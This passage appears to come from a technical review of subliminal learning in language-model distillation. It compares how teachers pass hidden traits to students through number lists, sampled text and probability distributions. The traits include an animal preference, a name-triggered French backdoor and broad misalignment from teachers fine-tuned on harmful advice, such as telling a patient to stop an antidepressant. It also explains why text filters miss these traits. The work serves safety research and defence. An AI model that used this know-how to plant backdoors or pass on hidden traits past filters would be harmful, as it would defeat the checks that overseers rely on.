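$$0.51 \ln\frac{0.51}{0.50} + 0.49 \ln\frac{0.49}{0.50} \approx 0.0002 \text{ nats}$$

Each draw from the teacher adds an average of 0.0002 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms) to the log odds that the text came from the teacher rather than the untrained model. After 10,000 draws, the total is 2 nats, or odds of about seven to one.

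No training corpus repeats one context 10,000 times, but the same weights produce the student's predictions at every position. If a trait shifts token probabilities by one percentage point at each of 10,000 different positions, and a single internal change accounts for all the shifts, the student can pool the evidence. A corpus of number lists has many thousands of positions, so it can carry a trait that nobody could detect at any one of them.

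Changes in the probability of rare tokens are harder to detect from samples. Suppose the trait also raises some token from one in a million to one in 100,000. The soft label shows the tenfold increase, whereas 10,000 samples have a 90% chance of not containing the token. However, the increase has little effect on the student at the start of training, when the gradient on the rare token's logit is about a thousand times smaller than on the logit of the token at 51%. Hinton and colleagues had the same problem when their teacher gave an image of a 2 a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3, and they solved it by raising the temperature of both networks during distillation. At a temperature of 20, which they used in their main digit experiment, a digit with a one-in-a-million chance gets half as much probability as the right answer.

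How much text a student needs in general is a question that Zhao and Zhu (2023) answered in *Towards the Fundamental Limits of Knowledge Transfer over Finite Domains* for an idealised case. Their student treats every context as a separate problem. The error is half the sum of the absolute differences between its probabilities and the teacher's, averaged over contexts. With $S$ contexts, a vocabulary of $A$ tokens and $n$ training positions, they proved how fast the best possible student's error must shrink in the worst case, ignoring constants and logarithms:

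| What the student receives at each position | Worst-case error |
|---|---|
| The sampled token | $\sqrt{SA/n}$ |
| The sampled token and its teacher probability | $SA/n$ |
| The full distribution | $S/n$ |

Halving the error takes four times as much data with sampled tokens, but only twice as much in the other two cases. Vocabulary size is irrelevant only with full distributions.

Knowing the probability of the sampled token helps only if the training loss uses it correctly. The obvious method is to weight each token's loss by its probability, but Zhao and Zhu showed that the student then converges on the squares of the teacher's probabilities, rescaled to add up to one. In the owl example, the student would give "owl" a probability of 87% instead of 67%. A different loss, based on squared differences between log probabilities, avoids this error.

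These rates apply to a student that copies its teacher separately in each context. Such a student learns nothing about contexts it hasn't seen, so it could never come to like owls from number lists. Real networks share weights between contexts, so the worst-case figures may be far too pessimistic for them.

### Temperature and greedy decoding

More text reduces sampling noise, but some ways of generating text discard information that no amount of text can restore. In greedy decoding (a temperature of zero), the software always picks the most likely token. If a trait raises the leading token's probability from 60% to 61%, the teacher and the untrained model still produce the same token at that position. But if the trait raises one of two tokens from 49% to 51%, greedy decoding switches from always picking the other token to always picking this one, so a single token reveals the small shift.

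In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2026) tested whether traits pass through sampled text because many samples together leak the teacher's probabilities. If so, greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, should suppress the transfer. They conclude that transfer doesn't require this leakage and attribute transfer to the roughly 5% to 18% of positions where teachers with different biases would write different tokens.

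Between the extremes, temperature changes which differences are easy to detect. At a temperature of one half, a token with 51% probability appears 52% of the time, while one with 50% still appears 50% of the time, so detecting the difference takes 2,500 draws instead of 10,000. At a temperature of 2, it takes 40,000. For the rare token, however, the higher temperature helps. If nearly all the remaining probability belongs to one other token, a temperature of 2 raises the teacher's rate from one in 100,000 to about one in 300, compared with one in 1,000 for the untrained model, and a few thousand samples would show the difference.

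In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief and colleagues varied the temperature at which teachers based on Qwen2.5-7B generated number lists. A preference for cats transferred best with greedy decoding, while a preference for eagles transferred better at higher temperatures. They suspect that the best temperature depends on how confident the teacher and student are at the digits where they differ. A confident teacher writes its distinctive digit every time under greedy decoding, but if its preference is spread over several digits, greedy decoding hides most of it. They haven't tested this explanation. They also point out that a very high temperature makes all tokens almost equally likely and leaves no signal.

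With full distributions, temperature determines how much the student takes from the teacher's less likely answers. Behrens and Zdeborová trained small transformers on addition in which the numbers wrap around at 113. One teacher had memorised 30% of all possible sums without learning the rule. At a temperature of 10, its students could reach 100% accuracy on memorised sums withheld from their training, provided they had seen enough of the others. Like the teacher, they failed on sums it had never learned. At a temperature of 0.1, the teacher's distributions put nearly all their probability on one answer, and the students' performance no longer depended on which teacher they had.

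### Truncation

Many text generators exclude unlikely tokens before sampling. If software removes every token below 10% from the owl-loving teacher's distribution, "dog" disappears, "owl" rises to 73% and "cat" rises to 27%. The ratio of "owl" to "cat" stays the same and a student can still learn it, but the text no longer contains any evidence about "dog".

Zur, Loftus and colleagues (2025), in *It's Owl in the Numbers*, tested a defence that let a GPT-4.1 nano teacher write only tokens with a probability above 5%. The student then named the owl about 28% of the time, down from 60%. If the untrained model's rate was the 12% that Cloud and colleagues measured, about a third of the increase survived. Unlikely tokens therefore seem to carry part of the preference, but the cut-off also changes the frequencies of the remaining tokens, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

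Truncating stored probabilities also distorts them. Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Logit Sampling*, analysed top-K training. For a token $i$ among the K most likely, the gradient on its logit is

$$\Big(\sum_{j \in K} p_T(j)\Big)\, p_S(i) - p_T(i)$$

This is zero when $p_S(i)$ equals $p_T(i)$ divided by the sum of the retained probabilities. The student therefore learns inflated probabilities for the top K tokens, and training pushes its probabilities for all other tokens towards zero. This happens whether or not the developer rescales the retained probabilities.

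The researchers compared this method with random sampling of several tokens per position from the teacher's distribution. They measured the angle between each method's gradient and the gradient from full distributions in a model with 300 million parameters:

| Tokens kept per position | Angle to the full-distribution gradient |
|---|---|
| 12 most likely | 58° |
| 50 most likely | 48° |
| 300 most likely | 30° |
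| 12 distinct tokens on average, sampled at random | 4° |

At any single position, the 12 most likely tokens approximate the teacher more closely than 12 randomly sampled tokens do. But top-K training makes the same kind of error at every position, so the errors add up, while random errors cancel. A student trained on the top 12 tokens predicted text worse than one trained without a teacher, with a loss of 2.87 against 2.81. A student trained on 12 randomly sampled tokens reached 2.75, the same as with full distributions. Google's random sampling for Gemma 3 avoids the bias in a similar way. Results from top-K training therefore don't reliably show what full distributions would pass on, particularly if K is small.

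### Recovering a known trait from number lists

Subliminal learning usually takes thousands of number lists. A few hundred may cover too few contexts to identify the trait, or they may cover enough but sampling noise obscures it. In *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested these explanations by training students on the same lists with either the sampled tokens or the teacher's full distributions. If coverage were the problem, full distributions on a few hundred lists wouldn't help much.

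They used a method from Morgulis and Hewitt's *Subliminal Steering* (2026), in which the trait is a steering vector. The teacher was Qwen2.5-7B or Gemma-2-9B with a vector $\Delta_T$ added to its activations in nearly all layers. The researchers optimised this vector on 50 questions and answers to make the model name a particular animal, and limited its length to keep its effect roughly linear. The student was the same model with a vector $\Delta_S$, initially zero, added in the same layers. Training changed only the 3,584 numbers in $\Delta_S$, so they could measure transfer directly as the cosine between the two vectors, without asking the student about animals.

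With enough lists, the first gradients from sampled tokens and full distributions pointed in nearly the same direction, though neither was well aligned with the teacher's vector. After many steps, students trained on full distributions recovered the vector almost perfectly from a few hundred lists. Students trained on sampled tokens levelled off well below that, even with tens of thousands of lists. The remaining question is why noise that barely affected the first gradient made such a large difference by the end of training.

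**The first gradient.** The explanation begins with the signal $J^\top(p_T - p_0)$, where $p_0$ contains the untrained model's probabilities and $J$ now lists how the logits respond to the vector. If $\Delta_T$ is short, it changes the logits by about $J\Delta_T$ and the probabilities by about $\Lambda J \Delta_T$, where $\Lambda = \mathrm{diag}(p_0) - p_0p_0^\top$ is the matrix $M$ from the theorem's proof. Averaged over all positions, the descent direction from full distributions is therefore

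$$-g_{\text{full}} \approx F\Delta_T, \qquad F = \mathbb{E}\big[J^\top \Lambda J\big]$$

$F$ is the Fisher information matrix. For a short vector $v$, the quantity $\tfrac{1}{2}v^\top F v$ is approximately the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without $v$, so $F$ measures how strongly each direction affects the numbers that the model writes. Sampled tokens add a noise term $\xi$:

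$$-g_{\text{text}} \approx F\Delta_T - \xi, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(\xi) \approx \frac{F}{N}$$

As the number of sampled tokens $N$ grows, both gradients approach $F\Delta_T$, a distorted version of the trait. It exaggerates the steep directions, which have a large effect on the numbers, and nearly omits the flat ones, which have a small effect.

Suppose, as an invented example, that $F$ has the value 1 in a steep direction and 0.01 in a flat one, and that the teacher's vector is (1, 1). The full-distribution gradient points along (1, 0.01), whose cosine with the teacher's vector is only 0.71. With 400 sampled tokens, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 in the steep direction and 0.005 in the flat one. A noisy gradient such as (1.05, 0.005) still points in almost exactly the same direction as (1, 0.01). But to recover the teacher's vector, training must in effect multiply the flat component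 by 100, which turns 0.01 into the correct value of 1 and also turns an error of 0.005 into 0.5.

**Gradual inversion.** Gradient descent performs this multiplication bit by bit. With a learning rate $\eta$, the fraction of the teacher's vector that a student trained on full distributions has recovered after $k$ steps, in a direction where $F$ has the value $\lambda$, is

$$\phi_k(\lambda) = 1 - (1 - \eta\lambda)^k$$

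With a learning rate of 1, the student in the example recovers the steep component in one step, but only 63% of the flat component after 100 steps and over 99% after 500. Chen and colleagues describe this as a gradual inversion of $F$. They checked it by training on full distributions for 500 lists. After 10,000 steps, the student had recovered 99% in the steepest group of directions and 77% in the flattest, and its vector had a cosine of 0.97 with the vector given by the formula.

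If the student trains on sampled tokens, the same process amplifies the noise. For a teacher component of size $\delta$, the expected squared error after $k$ steps is

$$\big[1 - \phi_k(\lambda)\big]^2\delta^2 + \frac{\lambda}{N}\left(\frac{\phi_k(\lambda)}{\lambda}\right)^2$$

The part with $\delta^2$ is what the student has yet to learn, and it shrinks with every step. The part with $N$ is amplified noise, which grows towards $1/(N\lambda)$. At some point, further training does more harm than good. For the flat direction in the example, where the squared error starts at 1, the formula gives these values:

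| Sampled tokens | Best number of steps | Error at that point | Error after unlimited training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 0.67 | 2 |
| 400 | 160 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 40,000 | about 600 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

Chen and colleagues observed this pattern in Qwen2.5-7B. With 500 lists, the error was lowest after 100 updates. By 1,000 updates it had risen to 2.76, which is worse than no training at all, since an untrained vector scores 1. Each time they doubled the number of lists, the best stopping point came later, at 190, 330, 560 and then 880 updates. The students trained on full distributions kept improving.

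The formula implies that more samples can lift the student past the plateau, because the noise falls in proportion to $1/N$. It also implies that extra passes through the same lists stop helping at some point, because rereading a fixed sample doesn't change its errors. In a further test, Chen and colleagues found that repeatedly sampling new lists for the same 500 prompts worked as well as collecting the same total number of lists for new prompts. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) contains a similar result for linear regression, where the variance due to the teacher's randomness falls as $1/k$ with $k$ answers per input. A developer without access to a teacher's probabilities can therefore approach the effect of full distributions by asking the teacher the same questions many times, though this costs correspondingly more.

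### How far the result extends

Chen and colleagues chose a very favourable case, in which the trait was a single known vector and the student could change only a vector of the same kind in the same place. A student trained with LoRA or on all its weights has far more ways to reproduce the teacher's numbers, so a few hundred lists may not be enough to identify the right one, even with full distributions. The analysis also treats $F$ as constant during training and the tokens within a list as independent, neither of which is quite true. Morgulis and Hewitt found that steering vectors transmit biases far more reliably than prompts do, so the amounts of data needed may also differ for prompted teachers.

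Some evidence suggests the mechanism may carry over. Blank and colleagues, who explain prompted traits with steering vectors, found in two open models that such a vector approximates the teacher's system prompt well. But this doesn't hold for every prompt, and nobody has yet measured the noise amplification in students that train more than a vector.

The cosine between two vectors is also a stricter measure than behaviour. Li and colleagues' student named the cat as often as its teacher did, but the vectors of Chen and colleagues' students, trained on sampled tokens from the same model, fell well short of matching the teacher's. The results aren't directly comparable because the two teachers acquired their preferences differently. Still, a student can probably copy a preference in full without recovering every component of the vector that produced it.

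## Measured comparisons of sampled text and full distributions

In experiments that compare the two, students trained on a teacher's full distributions usually pick up more of its behaviour than students trained on its sampled text, but the gap varies widely. For misalignment, sampled text passes on roughly two thirds to four fifths as much as full distributions do. In one experiment, it passes on none of a difficult skill. For passages the teacher has memorised, sampled text passes on slightly more than full distributions do.

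The table below gives each student's score, with the recovered share in brackets. The first two rows come from *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), and the five misalignment rows come from Askin and colleagues. The last row comes from *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (Borkar, Chadha and colleagues, 2026).

| Trait and student | Teacher | Sampled text | Teacher's probabilities | On-policy |
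|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a random network (R²) | 0.92 | 0.00 (0%) | 0.38 (41%) | not run |
| French replies to female names | 95.5% | 8.5% (unknown) | 23.5% (25%) | not run |
| Misalignment, Llama-3.1-8B, 4 teachers, general prompts | 83.3% | 57.6% (66%) | 71.5% (85%) | 67.2% (79%) |
| Misalignment, Llama-3.1-8B, 4 teachers, mathematics problems | 83.3% | 25.6% (25%) | 31.8% (33%) | 24.5% (23%) |
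| Misalignment, Llama-3.1-8B, 12 teachers | 52.1% | 29.8% (at most 57%) | 39.9% (at most 77%) | 41.2% (at most 79%) |
| Misalignment, Qwen3-14B, 12 teachers | 49.8% | 27.1% (at most 54%) | 39.7% (at most 80%) | 38.9% (at most 78%) |
| Misalignment, OLMo-3-7B, 12 teachers | 46.5% | 26.3% (at most 57%) | 36.0% (at most 77%) | 36.5% (at most 78%) |
| Passages that only the teacher had memorised | 1,955 | 50 (2.6%) | 18 (0.9%) | not run |

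None of these experiments has a separate control student for each channel, so the shares use substitute baselines. For the random network, the baseline is the score for always giving the average answer, which is zero. For the French replies, it is the 0.0% rate on prompts without a female name. The rows with four misaligned teachers use the untrained model's 6.7%. The rows with twelve have no published baseline, so the figure in brackets is the student's score divided by the teacher's. This ratio is an upper limit on the share, because subtracting the same baseline from both scores would lower it.

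### Predicting a random network

Dubiński and colleagues wanted to transfer to the student an ability that no language model could already have from its training data, so they built a small neural network with 420 random weights that turns four integers into four others. The teacher, a copy of Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, needed five passes through 50,000 examples to learn this function. The score, R², is the fraction of the variation in the correct answers that a model's predictions account for.

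The teacher then extended 250,000 short word lists and answered 10,000 ordinary instructions. The researchers discarded any text that contained a digit or a word from the task's prompt. One student trained on the teacher's 32 most likely tokens at each position, with their probabilities. The researchers also deleted digits, number words and sign words such as "minus" from these lists, so the probabilities could not explicitly refer to the task. A second student trained with the same settings on the tokens the teacher had sampled.

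The first student reached an R² of 0.38 and the second 0.00. Yet both gave every answer as four integers separated by commas, a format found in only 3 of 3,000 answers before training. Sampled text therefore passed on part of what the teacher had learned. The format is one coarse change that affects every answer, while the function probably depends on many fine adjustments that each have little effect on word lists. Sampling noise should obscure those adjustments before it obscures the format, but nobody has measured whether this explains the result.

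The student trained on the probabilities learned something that simpler methods did not provide. When the researchers described the network's architecture in a system prompt, the untrained model's average error was more than twice that of always giving the average answer. With 128 worked examples in the prompt, the model's error was still slightly larger than this baseline. A steering vector trained directly on the task matched the student on ordinary test inputs, with an R² of 0.39. When the researchers added 0.5 to every input, the vector's R² fell to 0.11, while the student's fell only to 0.29.

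However, 0.38 is the best result from three random networks. For the other two, the students trained on the teacher's probabilities reached 0.21 and 0.25, just below the 0.27 and 0.26 reached by a linear formula fitted to the teacher's training examples. Those students clearly learned something about the functions, but the evidence that they learned the nonlinear part is much weaker.

The failure of sampled text is also less conclusive than the 0.00 suggests, because it comes from one student, one corpus and one set of training settings. The student went through the same texts 20 times at a high learning rate of 0.001. Identical settings make the comparison cleaner, but they can favour the less noisy channel, because repeated passes through fixed samples eventually amplify their errors. With a lower learning rate, fewer passes or more text, the student might have learned part of the skill.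 Sampled text can pass on a skill in other cases, as when Dubiński and colleagues used it to improve letter counting in a student that could already count letters, though badly.

### A backdoor learned from number lists

Dubiński and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B to have a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger. The model answered in French when the prompt gave a female name and in English otherwise. This teacher then wrote number lists, and the researchers restricted its probabilities to the 29 tokens that can occur in such lists, so neither the names nor any French could reach the students. After 16 passes through 90,000 lists, three students answered in French on an average of 23.5% of prompts with female names, and never on prompts with male names or no name. The rate was 20.2% for female names that the teacher had not been trained on.

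The student trained on sampled text needed many more lists, first answering in French after about 3.4 million. Its rate of French answers peaked at 17.0% and had fallen to 8.5% by the end of the 4.5 million lists.

Several other things changed between the runs, so probabilities alone may not account for the 50-fold difference in data. The teacher of the sampled-text student got its backdoor from a steering vector, and Dubiński and colleagues do not report how often that teacher answered in French. The 90,000 lists were the half that best distinguished the teacher from the untrained model, and they describe no such selection for the 4.5 million. The ratio is also based on distinct lists. Sixteen passes through 90,000 lists amount to 1.44 million examples, so if the other student read its lists once, it processed only about three times as many.

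The adapters also differed, and this may matter more than whether the student learned from sampled text or probabilities. The students trained on probabilities used rank-8 LoRA on the attention layers only. When the researchers applied rank 8 to all the main layers of both teacher and student, the French rate never exceeded 1.0%. With rank 1 on all layers, it was 3.5%. The student trained on sampled text also used rank 1 on all layers and reached a higher rate, but it had far more data.

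Response rates can also miss transfer. The researchers measured how much a female name, compared with a male one, shifts the log odds of a French answer over an English one. The shift averaged 42.1 in the teachers and 12.0 in their students, so the students recovered 29% of it. The three students' shifts ranged only from 10.0 to 15.6, while their rates of French answers ranged from 15.0% to 38.8%. A modest difference in the shift can thus become a large difference in behaviour. Some other students trained on sampled text acquired a measurable shift but never answered in French.

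### Misalignment through three channels

Askin and colleagues ran the best-controlled comparison. They fine-tuned each teacher on harmful responses in one narrow area, which combined a subject (medicine, finance or sport) with a task (advice, tutoring, criticism or summarising). In one training example, a user who feels well after nine months on an antidepressant is told that it is fine to simply stop taking it.

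Each student then trained on 240 general prompts about 29 topics, with up to five responses per prompt. For the two channels that use the teacher's text, Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash scored each response from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence, and the researchers kept only those that scored at least 60 on both. In the final test, a response counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

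All three channels used the same prompts, number of responses, batch size and number of training steps. The researchers also tried six learning rates for each channel and reported the best run, which removes the main doubt about the random-network result. In all three model families, students trained on sampled text were still about 10 to 13 percentage points less misaligned than students trained on full distributions. Students trained with on-policy distillation came within about a percentage point of those trained on full distributions.

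Further passes did not close the gap. In a separate epoch-by-epoch record for Llama, students trained on full distributions averaged 40.2% after one pass and 43.5% after three, while those trained on sampled text averaged 31.9% and 33.5%. These rates are somewhat higher than in the main comparison, but the difference between the two groups is similar.

Part of this gap could be sampling noise, because the corpus contained at most 1,200 short responses. More text should reduce this noise, but Askin and colleagues did not vary the number of responses to the general prompts.

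The filter may account for another part. Suppose a misaligned teacher begins a reply with "Yes" 30% of the time and "Please" 70% of the time, and every reply that begins with "Yes" is harmful. The filter removes those replies, so a student of sampled text trains only on replies that begin with "Please". A student of full distributions trains on the same harmless replies, but the probabilities at the first position still include the 30% for "Yes". The two signals would therefore differ on average, however much filtered text the first student trained on. The experiment cannot separate this effect from noise, because the students of both channels trained on filtered responses.

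Changing the prompts affected the recovered share more than switching between sampled text and full distributions. In a second comparison, four Llama teachers answered 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset instead of the general prompts. Although this gave the students more than six times as many responses, the recovered share fell from 66% to 25% for sampled text and from 85% to 33% for full distributions. Sampled text passed on 79% as much misalignment as full distributions with the general prompts and 75% as much with mathematics. Askin and colleagues suggest that the teacher's misalignment has fewer chances to affect the next token in solutions to mathematics problems.

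Transfer in the opposite direction was almost complete. When the researchers trained misaligned students with an aligned teacher on the general prompts, all three channels brought misalignment close to the level of the original models. Askin and colleagues suspect that the models' earlier safety training made this easier. They also left out the filter in these runs, so the sampled text represented the aligned teacher more faithfully than the filtered text had represented the misaligned teachers.

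### Transfer without any text from the teacher

In Askin and colleagues' on-policy runs, the students wrote the training text and the teacher only scored it, so the teacher's influence cannot have come from the words. The students were well-behaved at the start, yet they became about as misaligned as those that had received full distributions on the teacher's own text.

One possible explanation is that the student occasionally writes something harmful and the teacher's scores reinforce it. To test this, Askin and colleagues had Gemini check every response before the student trained on it. The check removed 15% to 20% of the responses but made almost no difference:

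| Student | Misaligned answers without the check | Misaligned answers with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.3% | 39.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 36.8% | 37.6% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 34.4% | 33.8% |

Reinforcing openly harmful responses therefore cannot be the main cause. The teacher's scores must also change how the student writes harmless responses, in a way that carries over to other prompts.

Other experiments kept the misaligned teacher's full distributions but took the text from elsewhere. When the untrained student had written all the text in advance, transfer was about as strong as with the teacher's text. With a misaligned Qwen teacher, the average rate of misaligned answers was 62.4% when the text came from the teacher's own family, 59.9% when it came from OLMo and 58.9% when it came from Llama, although similarly misaligned models had written all three sets of text. Another experiment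 used reference solutions that no teacher had written, for 2,000 mathematics problems. Llama students trained on those solutions with the teacher's probabilities gave misaligned answers 21.8% of the time, compared with 28.0% with the teacher's own solutions and 6.7% before training.

Tang and colleagues found the same for animal preferences. Their student models acquired the teacher's preference whether they trained on text they had generated or on documents from the Pile, an existing text collection. This held for either direction of the KL divergence. Transfer was similar for the two sources of text at the several values of K where the researchers compared them. The extra transfer therefore comes mainly from the probabilities and depends much less on who wrote the text.

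In on-policy distillation, the student receives only the teacher's log probability for each token, yet this one number can compete with a distribution over the whole vocabulary. The student writes fresh text throughout training instead of rereading one fixed sample, and the log probability is an exact value rather than a random draw. In Zhao and Zhu's idealised case, adding the probability of the sampled token removes much of the disadvantage of hard labels, but the parallel is loose because their student learns from tokens that the teacher drew. On mathematics problems, on-policy distillation lost its advantage and passed on no more misalignment than sampled text did.

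### Sooner and more consistently, but not always more

Tang and colleagues compared hard and soft labels in Pythia-160M, a language model with only 160 million parameters. They measured the probability that a model completes sentences such as "My favorite animal is the" with the target animal and subtracted the same probability for a matched control student.

In the hard-label experiment, students trained on 10,000 number lists from each of 102 teachers that preferred dogs. The median increase in this preference was 0.04 after one pass through the lists and 0.18 after ten. In the soft-label experiment, students trained on-policy with the teacher's full distributions. After about 5,000 texts, their median increase was between 0.09 and 0.31, depending on the animal, and every student was above its control. In a related experiment on Pile documents, a few hundred distinct texts, each reused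 many times, produced about 90% of the transfer from 20,000 texts. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding that full distributions on a few hundred lists can be enough for transfer.

Hard labels can still pass on a great deal. With five of the recipes for making a dog-loving teacher, the students' average probability for "dog" was 73%, compared with 1% in the controls. That is higher than the largest median increase with soft labels, 0.43.

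These figures do not give a ratio between the channels, because the teachers differed too much. The hard-label teachers had trained directly on 50 sentences stating the preference. Most soft-label teachers had picked it up from documents that mention it in passing, and the Pythia-160M teachers meant to prefer bears chose "bear" only 28% of the time on average. The hard-label experiments also covered many teacher recipes, including poor ones, while the main soft-label experiments used one standard recipe, which could explain some of the soft-label results' greater consistency. Tang and colleagues warn that they cannot attribute a difference in timing between the two sets of experiments to the training objective alone.

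### How much of the transfer is open leakage

A teacher model that likes bears may write a text about gardening that never mentions them. After "The children were delighted by the", it may still give "bear" a noticeable probability, even though the text continues with "flowers". A student trained on the full distribution receives that probability. If the student learns to prefer bears mainly from such probabilities, the trait is clearly visible in the training data, but in a part that ordinary text filters do not examine.

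Tang and colleagues excluded any student-written passage that mentioned an animal or an associated word, such as "cub" or "grizzly". This filter removed about a quarter of what the students of biased teachers wrote, compared with 4% for the controls. A language model that checked samples of the remaining text found possible references to the target animal in 0.29% of the students' passages and 0.09% of the controls'. Few references therefore remained in the text, but the loss still included the probability of "bear" at every position.

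To test whether the students needed the complete distribution, they first limited the loss to the teacher's K most likely tokens. Transfer was strongest when K was between 5 and 30, and weaker with the whole vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

A possible reason is that top-K training inflates the probabilities of the retained tokens, as Anshumann and colleagues found. If the teacher gives its ten most likely tokens a total of 50%, including 2% for "bear", the student's target for "bear" is 4%. This would strengthen a preference wherever the animal's name enters the top ten. Tang and colleagues found that their teacher ranked words related to bears among its ten most likely tokens more than a hundred times as often as the untrained model did. However, the students became worse at predicting ordinary text as K fell, and at K = 1 Pythia-160M was so damaged that the researchers excluded the results.

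They then removed 43 tokens for the names of ten animals, singular and plural, with and without capitals. They did this before computing the probabilities and choosing the top ten, so the loss no longer depended directly on those tokens. Transfer between copies of Pythia-160M fell sharply but stayed above the control. Almost no transfer remained from Pythia-160M to the larger Pythia-410M.

Most of the top-ten transfer in these experiments was therefore open leakage through the names of animals. The rest could be a subliminal signal, or it could come from related words such as "cub" and "grizzly", which were not among the 43 tokens. The test covers only small K, where truncation may exaggerate the role of the names, so it does not establish how much of the transfer with full distributions is open leakage.

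Leakage of this kind can't explain Dubiński and colleagues' results. They filtered the probabilities as well as the text, so the students trained on probabilities received no French words and no numbers that could describe the random network. The recovered shares of 41% and 25% are therefore evidence that a teacher's probabilities can pass on a trait without any explicit reference to it.

The misalignment results lie somewhere between these cases. Askin and colleagues filtered the responses but not the probabilities, and their general prompts included requests for advice, where one different token can often begin a harmful continuation. Transfer fell sharply with mathematics problems, which suggests that much of the transfer with general prompts depended on these harmful continuations. But mathematics differs from advice in many other ways, and nobody has repeated the experiment with the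 harmful continuations removed from the teacher's distributions. The 85% recovered from full distributions therefore measures total transfer, not subliminal transfer alone.

### Memorised passages

Borkar and colleagues found an exception to the advantage of soft labels. They fine-tuned Pythia-12B on a million web texts and used it to teach Pythia-1.4B. They also trained a second Pythia-1.4B directly on the web texts, without a teacher. They then gave each model the first 50 tokens of a text and checked whether it reproduced the next 50 exactly. They counted a text as inherited if the teacher and the student had memorised it but the model without a teacher had not.

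Of 1,955 passages that the teacher had memorised, a student trained on the teacher's full distributions inherited 18, and a student trained on text written by the teacher inherited 50. Overall, each student memorised about 0.07% of the texts, less than half the 0.17% memorised by a model trained without a teacher. The student trained on full distributions had also memorised about 70% of the passages that the student trained on text had memorised, and most were passages that the model without a teacher had memorised too. The difference in what the students inherited therefore concerns a few dozen unusually difficult passages.

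Borkar and colleagues attribute the lower memorisation with soft labels to the difference in training targets. A small model may lack the capacity to predict a difficult passage with confidence. Hard labels still push it towards certainty about each recorded token, while soft labels let it stay uncertain where it cannot match the teacher.

The two students' training differed in more than the targets, however. To create the hard-label data, the researchers gave the teacher the first 50 tokens of each text and always took its most likely continuation. They later tested the student with the same opening tokens, so wherever the teacher had memorised a passage, the hard-label data contained the exact answer to the test. The soft-label student trained on the original web texts with probabilities computed at a temperature of 2, and the researchers found that higher temperatures reduce memorisation.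 A fair comparison would sample the hard labels at temperature 1 and compute the soft labels at the same temperature.

In Behrens and Zdeborová's experiments, by contrast, soft labels let students recover memorised answers that were missing from the training data. But their test required only a single label, while Borkar and colleagues required 50 correct tokens in a row. A student with an independent 98% chance of getting each token right would complete only 36% of such passages. Exact recall can therefore be rare even when much of the teacher's knowledge has passed to the student.

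Inheriting a memorised passage is also different from inheriting a disposition. The hard-label student's training text contained the memorised words, and a search could find them, but a preference for bears or a readiness to give harmful advice has no single wording to copy.

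## What in the text carries the trait

The signal that carries a teacher model's preference for owls through ten thousand number lists may sit in particular numbers, at particular positions, or in a faint bias across the whole corpus. A researcher would have to know which before searching for it. Each idea has some evidence, but none explains every result.

### Entangled tokens

Zur and colleagues trace the effect to the last step of a model's computation. At each position the model condenses what it has read into a hidden state $h$, a list of a few thousand numbers. Every token $v$ has a fixed output vector $u_v$ of the same length, and its logit is the dot product $u_v \cdot h$. With 262,000 tokens, as in Gemma 3, these vectors can't all be at right angles, so some unrelated tokens have overlapping vectors. Researchers call this limit the softmax bottleneck and the overlapping tokens entangled.

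Suppose a system prompt shifts the hidden state by a small amount $\delta$ along the owl's output vector. The logit of a number $n$ then changes by

$$\Delta z_n = \delta\; u_n \cdot u_{\text{owl}}$$

If the two vectors overlap, making "owl" more likely also makes the number more likely. Hadley and Gultepe give "087" as an example of a token entangled with "Owl". A teacher with a preference for owls would output 087 slightly more often than usual, and a student that learned to do the same would also become more likely to output "owl". Zur and colleagues found that certain numbers raise the logits of certain animals and vice versa.

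A side effect of this kind should make the student say "owl" in all sorts of contexts, but the evidence for that is mixed. Blank and colleagues report that a student with an acquired love of cats never names the cat as its least favourite animal, whereas the reader who replicated the owl experiment saw a small rise on that question. Tang and colleagues gave their students arithmetic and general-knowledge prompts, where an animal would be a very odd answer, and the target animal's probability rose much less than on questions about preferences. Blank and colleagues also report a more direct test of entanglement by Schrodi and colleagues, who trained only on tokens that were not entangled with the animal and found that the preference still passed.

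Part of the disagreement comes from the word "entangled", for which *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) distinguishes four possible meanings. The animal and the number may rise and fall together in the model's output, their output vectors may point in similar directions, the animal may be readable from a temporary hidden state, or that state may control the answer. Evidence for one of these does not establish the others. Tokenisation can also mislead, because some models store a number as one token and others as several. In two Qwen models, the link between animals and multi-token numbers seemed to reverse sign, but the reversal disappeared when the researchers compared only numbers of the same length.

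*Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) tests whether overlapping vectors cause transfer. The researchers trained a student on soft labels for noise inputs, then replaced the output vector through which it expressed the trait. Replacements with no entanglement produced no leakage, and across 27 replacements, leakage tended to grow with entanglement (a rank correlation of 0.73). In the usual experiment with sampled number lists, entanglement also contributed to the transfer but was not the main cause. This agrees with what Schrodi and colleagues found when they removed the entangled tokens.

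### Divergence tokens

Schrodi and colleagues trace the transfer mainly to divergence tokens, which occur at the small share of positions where teachers with different biases would write different tokens. As *Subliminal Steering* (Morgulis and Hewitt) summarises it, the prompt and the text so far largely determine the next token at most positions, so a bias toward owls makes no difference there. At some positions, several continuations are about equally plausible, and the bias can determine which one the teacher writes. The student learns most of the bias from these few tokens.

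Cloud and colleagues' theorem gives a reason to expect that the trait is carried mostly at positions where the model is undecided about the next token. In their formula, each position contributes the variance of the logit changes under the model's own probabilities. Suppose two tokens can come next and the trait raises the logit of one of them by 0.1. If each token has a probability of 50%, the variance is 0.0025. If one has a probability of 99.9%, the variance is about 0.00001, which is 250 times smaller.

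Blank and colleagues object that divergence tokens show where the signal is but not how it works. A student may learn to write 347 instead of 412 after a certain opening, but that doesn't explain why it would then prefer owls. It could have memorised the choice or changed in some way unrelated to animals.

### Many weak correlations

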